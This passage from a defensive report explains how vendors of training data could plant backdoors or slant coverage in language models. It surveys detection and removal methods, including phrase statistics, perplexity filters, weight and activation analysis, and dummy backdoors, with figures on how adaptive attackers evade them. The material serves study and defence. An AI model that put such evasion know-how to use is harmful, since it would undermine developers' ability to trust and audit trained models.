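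S is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 for the questions users ask and 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70 for the vendor's questions. All 1,000 answers to the vendor's questions are correct, and 800 of them describe a drawback.

The arithmetic describes the data, and a model trained on these records may not end up with the same lean. It could still answer all five questions correctly. Any slant would be more likely to appear when a user asked whether to buy a cast-iron pan, because that answer involves selecting which facts to mention. The answer might start with the weight and the rust. But the pretraining data includes a lot of text about pans, which could easily outweigh 1,000 short answers.

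The experiment by Yan and colleagues is the closest evidence, but it doesn't directly test one-sided selection, because they did not choose questions whose honest answers leaned one way. Bowen and colleagues studied bias that came from hostile answers. One-sided selection would have to create bias through correct answers, and the case that it can is still mostly an inference from the arithmetic.

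### Why a skew says little about intent

Jagielski, Dutta and their colleagues deliberately targeted chosen groups, but their attacks relied on wrong labels or reversed rankings. The studies of missing languages, harms and subjects were not attacks; researchers either found existing gaps or created them to see how far training would generalise. Together, these results suggest, but do not show, that a vendor could exploit omission or over-representation with correct labels.

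Even a large skew in a real delivery would be weak evidence of sabotage, because ordinary business decisions, such as whom to hire, can produce the same pattern. For example, a vendor with no Hausa speakers will deliver no Hausa data. Neuwinger and colleagues note that recruiting native speakers to write harmful prompts is slow and expensive, and that human testers rarely cover less common languages at scale.

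Pay could have a similar effect, because a worker who earns a fixed sum for each accepted prompt has a reason to stick to subjects that are quick to write about. A question about boiling eggs takes less time to write than one about pension law. If the instructions are only to write "a wide range of everyday questions", the worker hasn't broken them. The SNLI workers who wrote so many sentences about cats were also following their instructions.

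A dishonest vendor could offer any of these explanations, and some might be true. A shortfall would look more suspicious if the vendor had supplied comparable prompts before and still fell short after the developer ordered a fixed number on the subject.

### Comparing the order, the delivery and real use

A developer can compare the mix of subjects it ordered with the mix the vendor delivered and the mix users ask about. Here are invented figures for an order of 10,000 prompts.

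| Subject | Commissioned | Delivered | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| Travel | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| Health | 20% | 9% | 24% |
| Money | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Coding | 20% | 30% | 30% |

The vendor needs to explain why it delivered 900 health prompts instead of 2,000. If each prompt had a 20% chance of being about health, the total would usually vary by about 40, so chance can't account for a shortfall of 1,100. Travel is overrepresented compared with real use, but that was the developer's decision. For coding, the vendor departed from the order and happened to match real use. A developer that compared the delivery only with real use would wrongly blame the vendor for the travel prompts and miss that the vendor hadn't followed the order on coding.

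Real use is a sensible reference for everyday requests. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), a model trained on answers to real chatbot users' prompts did better on new prompts from the same source than one trained on answers to synthetic prompts, as one would expect. But real use is a poor target for safety data, because dangerous requests are rare and a developer may reasonably want far more of them in training than users would send.

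The comparison also depends on how the categories are drawn. Health prompts could make up exactly 20% of a delivery without any of them mentioning contraception. Jagielski and colleagues suggested using a varied test set that people have carefully annotated by group, but they noted a similar limit, that it works only if the developer knows which groups an attacker might choose.

Counting the questions on each subject would not reveal one-sided selection. The developer in the cast-iron example ordered 1,000 questions about the pans and received 1,000. To find the skew, the developer would have to compare them with the questions its users ask about the pans, and notice that four fifths of the vendor's questions were about weight and rust.

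## Checks on the prompts and on the trained model

A developer that counts its prompts by subject can also count how often particular words and phrases appear with particular answers. This works even when every label is correct, because the check is for a link between a phrase and an answer across many records. After training, the developer can also examine the model for signs of a backdoor.

### Phrases that predict the answer too well

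The earlier example was an order for 10,000 film reviews, half of them positive. Suppose 50 people wrote 200 each. For every short phrase, a program counts how many reviews contain it, how many of those are positive, and how many people wrote them. The figures are invented.

| Phrase | Reviews | Marked positive | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a masterpiece | 120 | 117 | 46 |
| waste of time | 150 | 4 | 47 |
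| in the second half | 210 | 104 | 49 |
| a wet afternoon | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| let my tea go cold | 31 | 31 | 1 |

If a phrase has nothing to do with the verdict, each review containing it has an even chance of being positive. When k of n reviews are positive, a standard measure of how surprising that is would be

z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

"A wet afternoon" scores 10, which is too high to be due to chance. The program can also find phrases planted in far fewer reviews. The probability that all 26 reviews containing a phrase are positive by chance is 1 in 67 million, so even half a million phrases that each appear in 26 reviews should produce fewer than 0.01 false alarms.

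False alarms come mainly from phrases that predict the answer for a good reason, rather than from luck. "A masterpiece" scores 10.4, higher than the planted phrase, because people use it to praise films. Someone has to read the list and judge whether there is a good reason for each phrase to predict the answer.

The last column makes that easier. If 100 uses of a phrase were spread at random over the 50 writers, about 43 writers would have used it at least once, but only two wrote about wet afternoons. The cold tea probably comes from one person with a favourite expression. Replacing 131 reviews is cheap, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether either phrase is sabotage.

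Chat data are harder to check by counting because the answers don't fall into two classes. The developer has to choose what to look for, such as refusals, brand names or hostility, and will miss a link to anything it didn't choose. For a topic trigger, it also has to sort the prompts by subject instead of by phrase, though sometimes a name would be enough. The original Alpaca data hardly mentioned Joe Biden, for example, so after Yan and colleagues planted their questions, a list of unusually common names would probably have included his.

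### Records of who wrote each prompt

The developer can fill in the "writers" column only if each record identifies its author. A fuller record would also give the date, the instructions the worker received, and any source text or AI tool the worker used.

Reviewers can use records of who wrote each prompt and demonstration to trace planted data, though they can't detect it from the records alone. If they find a few planted demonstrations in a random sample, they can pull everything else the same people wrote, including prompts in the developer's preference data. Checking both datasets matters because Sanderson and colleagues found that a trigger planted in both can survive training that removes it when it is planted in only one.

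The vendor usually keeps the records, so they protect better against a dishonest worker than against a dishonest firm. They also require monitoring workers more closely, and they won't show whether a worker secretly used a chatbot.

### Perplexity filters

Loss and quality filters look for answers that fit their prompts badly, while a perplexity filter looks for words that fit badly in the prompt. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n words, it is

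PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ) )

ONION, a filter that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, deletes each word in turn and measures how far the text's perplexity falls. A large fall suggests that somebody inserted the word, so the filter removes it. Qi and colleagues designed ONION for prompts sent to a finished model, but a developer could also run it on training prompts, without labels or knowledge of the trigger. A language model has to score the text once for every word, or about 400 times for a 400-word prompt.

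A filter that flags surprising text can easily catch a random string in the middle of a sentence. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) explains that inserted words can look unnatural in context, and that attackers have since moved to triggers that blend in with legitimate requests. The phrase "a wet afternoon" hardly makes a film review more surprising, and a topic trigger may involve no inserted words at all. The filter will also flag harmless oddities such as foreign names and typing errors, and a developer that deleted them all would damage good prompts.

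### Writing new answers to the vendor's prompts

For demonstrations, a developer could keep a vendor's prompts and have its own staff write all the answers. Preference data can be split the same way, with one person writing the prompt and another ranking the answers.

It should work well when the attack depends on the planted answers. This was the case with the topic triggers of Yan and colleagues, where the planted questions had almost no effect when paired with honest answers.

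The nearest evidence on triggers made of particular words comes from *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted a known trigger that made models answer harmful requests, then trained the models on prompts that contained the trigger and ended in a refusal. The trigger's success rate fell from between 73% and 84% to 3% or less. Ordinary refusal training, with no trigger in the prompts, was much weaker against an unknown trigger word, which still worked 58% of the time on a Llama model. A vendor's prompts contain the vendor's trigger, so training on new answers to those prompts would teach the model to ignore the trigger, even if the developer never learns what it is.

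New answers do not help against correctly labelled examples such as the wet-afternoon reviews, because the new labels would match the old ones. They also do not correct skewed coverage, because honest answers to questions about the drawbacks of cast-iron pans will still describe drawbacks. If the vendor left out a subject, there are no prompts about it to answer. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* calls poisoning by deletion understudied, whether the attacker removes part of a record or all of it.

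The cost of rewriting the demonstrations depends on the data. Demonstrations made up only about 8% of the text in InstructGPT's SFT records, so rewriting them would have been fairly cheap. But when a specialist needs hours to write an ideal response, the developer would be paying again for much of what it had just bought. It could have a model write the responses instead, but it would then have to trust that model.

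### Harmful text inside a useful record

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, tested two content filters, Granite Guardian 3.0 and ShieldGemma, on records that combined school mathematics problems with a harmful question and its answer. The filters blocked far fewer of these records than of records containing only the harmful question and answer.

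The researchers' alternative, DR-SFT, works on single words during training. It compares two reference models, one safe and one that the researchers had made unsafe by training it on harmful data. Let p be the probability that the safe model gives the next word of an answer, and n the probability that the unsafe one gives it. With the settings in the paper, the word's weight in training simplifies to roughly

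w = min( 1, 2p / (p + n) )

Ordinary words are about equally likely under both models, so they keep their full effect. A word with a probability of 1% under the safe model and 50% under the unsafe one has about 4% of its normal effect.

In one experiment, the planted data taught models to refuse harmful questions asked alone but answer them when they appeared with a mathematics problem. Any mathematics problem would work, so this is closer to a topic trigger than to a trigger phrase. The table shows attack success rates for two collections of harmful questions. Constrained SFT was the better of two earlier defences.

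| Model and harmful questions | Ordinary SFT | Constrained SFT | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, HEx-PHI | 85.5% | 67.6% | 26.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, BeaverTails | 74.8% | 68.4% | 49.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HEx-PHI | 91.2% | 80.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, BeaverTails | 71.3% | 64.2% | 38.5% |

The paper reports a 61.2% improvement for DR-SFT over Constrained SFT, but this figure is the gap in percentage points in the best of the four cases. The smallest gap is 19 points. DR-SFT beats the other methods but leaves a backdoor that works 20% to 49% of the time, which is still serious.

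DR-SFT reduced ordinary ability only slightly. In a related test, Llama 2 scored 38.1 on mathematics problems with DR-SFT and 40.6 without it. The developer also has to build the unsafe reference model, and An and colleagues warn that the method may miss kinds of harm that this model was not trained on. The main experiments do not include an attacker who adapts to the defence. DR-SFT works by recognising harmful words in the answers, so it does not work when the planted answers are harmless or correct.

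### The 2024 competition to find planted triggers

A developer can search a trained model for the trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers in five Llama 2 models, each with 7 billion parameters. The organisers had planted a different trigger string in each model, using the preference attack that Rando and Tramèr had developed the year before. They poisoned 25% of the comparisons to make the backdoors strong. Entrants received the models and a clean reward model, and had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible.

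One of the 12 valid entries contained one of the five triggers exactly and a second trigger without its final exclamation mark. This was hard to do, since each position in a string could hold any of about 32,000 tokens. But the entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, and the organisers had told them that the triggers contained no spaces.

The two best teams also relied on having five models trained from the same base model, which let them look for tokens whose internal representations differed most between the models. For four of the models, this cut the winning team's candidates from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several such models to compare. The contest covered only fixed strings, and the organisers did not design the backdoors to resist the search.

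For one model, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger, although the two shared no tokens. The string was a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### Newer searches for a trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without comparing several models. Backdoored models tend to memorise their planted examples, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce pieces of its training data. It then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. Partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

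According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files but no further training, so running it takes fairly little compute. It works less well when the planted behaviour varies from answer to answer, as a slanted opinion would. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, or that an attacker has trained the model to recognise only in their exact wording.

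Other methods build up a trigger by trying different words and keeping those that bring out the suspected behaviour. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports results for one of these, CSO, on four models with up to 12 billion parameters. CSO recovered a three-token phrase in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, compared with 7 to 19 for an older method. Both methods always found one-token triggers. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), CSO was also by far the best of the methods compared on classification tasks. All of these results are for fixed words and phrases that no attacker had adapted to the search.

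Broader tests have been less encouraging. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques detected that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably elicited the backdoor behavior, and the searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead, as happened in the 2024 contest. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. Some of its poisoned models had unusual scores on truthfulness tests and became easier to jailbreak in general. A developer might notice those changes without knowing the trigger.

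### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without running the suspect model at all. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to one set of the model's weights (its parameters), and x(k) the base model's internal representation of token k. The size of their product,

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's handling of that token. The raw scores are almost useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of one base model tend to score the same tokens highly. For two clean versions, the correlation was 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each score with its usual value in clean versions:

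z(k) = ( s(k) − clean average ) / clean standard deviation

The backdoor made a model agree with a wrong answer the user had suggested, and an eighth of the training examples contained the trigger phrase. Khilar tested the method on 14 ordinary backdoors in two models of about 360 million parameters each. Every time, the highest-ranked candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger.

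The same scores can provide a simple test for whether a model has a backdoor. The original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the others. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. Six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

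The method requires the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. A developer that trains its own assistant has the base model and can make the clean versions if it has some data it trusts, even if those data cover a different task. It could also search the purchased data for the recovered word to find out who supplied that word. In a test on six models, deleting the word from users' prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. In a test on other backdoored models, a round of ordinary clean fine-tuning left the rate at 99%.

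Khilar tested only phrases, and no model in the main results had more than half a billion parameters. The models' small size is a concern because an earlier detector that also used only the weights had perfect accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than guessing at 7 billion.

When Khilar played an attacker who knew the method, recovery failed on all 16 models in one test and both models in another, in some cases without weakening the backdoor. Both attacks required control over the training process, which a vendor that sells prompts and answers doesn't have. Khilar notes a similar divide in theoretical work. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, someone who constructs a model's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. A recent paper by Kaneko argues that an attacker who has to teach the backdoor through training data can't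 do this. A vendor could still adapt its data to evade the method, and Khilar's experiments don't show how well the method would work in that case.

### Subjects that a model treats differently

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) describe the most relevant method for topic triggers in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the backdoor. The researchers then gave both models 518 groups of ten new prompts and ranked the groups by how much the two models' activity differed.

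One suspect model, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor, yet they ranked first of the 518 groups. The method can therefore point to the subject of a trigger that nobody has guessed. It also ranked relevant groups better than chance for the other seven backdoored models, some of which had fixed strings as triggers. But a fixed string has no related subjects, so a defender who doesn't already know the string is unlikely to find it this way.

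The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two released Chinese models. For DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups reached the top ten. The researchers also placed by hand a few groups close to the triggers, so a large collection of real users' prompts would be a fairer test.

Each check requires a clean model to start from and a fine-tuning run. It produces a ranked list even for a clean model, so somebody has to investigate the top entries. Haselhorst and colleagues also searched one of their own backdoored models for memorised planted data, as Microsoft's scanner does, and found only weak signs of it.

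The paper also tests an attacker who controls training and adapts to the method, but only for the Harry Potter backdoor. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, which the paper counts as a failure for the attacker. But in one of those runs, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter prompts dropped to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed them.

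### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Iwahana and colleagues' method doesn't require searching for the unknown trigger. The developer plants a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same internal changes, removing the dummy should weaken the unknown one too. In the models they examined, two backdoors with the same purpose shifted the internal activity in similar directions, especially in the later layers.

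The tests covered three kinds of unknown trigger, each planted with 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones. The table shows the attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary refusal training | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

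The dummy brought the rate down to 3% or less on Qwen and Mistral models of about 7 billion parameters. It also worked when the developer added the dummy examples to a poisoned dataset before training, as a developer that has bought data could do.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked common refusal phrases, which may inflate the success rates for style triggers. Requests written in the style of the Bible counted as successful 72% to 86% of the time, even on models that had never trained on that style as a trigger.

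The method removes backdoors without detecting them, so it produces no false alarms, but its drawbacks apply even if the model was clean. Quality scores mostly held up, but on Mistral they fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 when the researchers repaired a finished model.

The experiments tested words, styles and sentence structures as triggers, but not topics, and did not include an attacker who had adapted to the defence. The biggest limitation is that the developer has to guess the attacker's aim. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult users and the unknown backdoor made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy left the unknown backdoor almost as strong as before.
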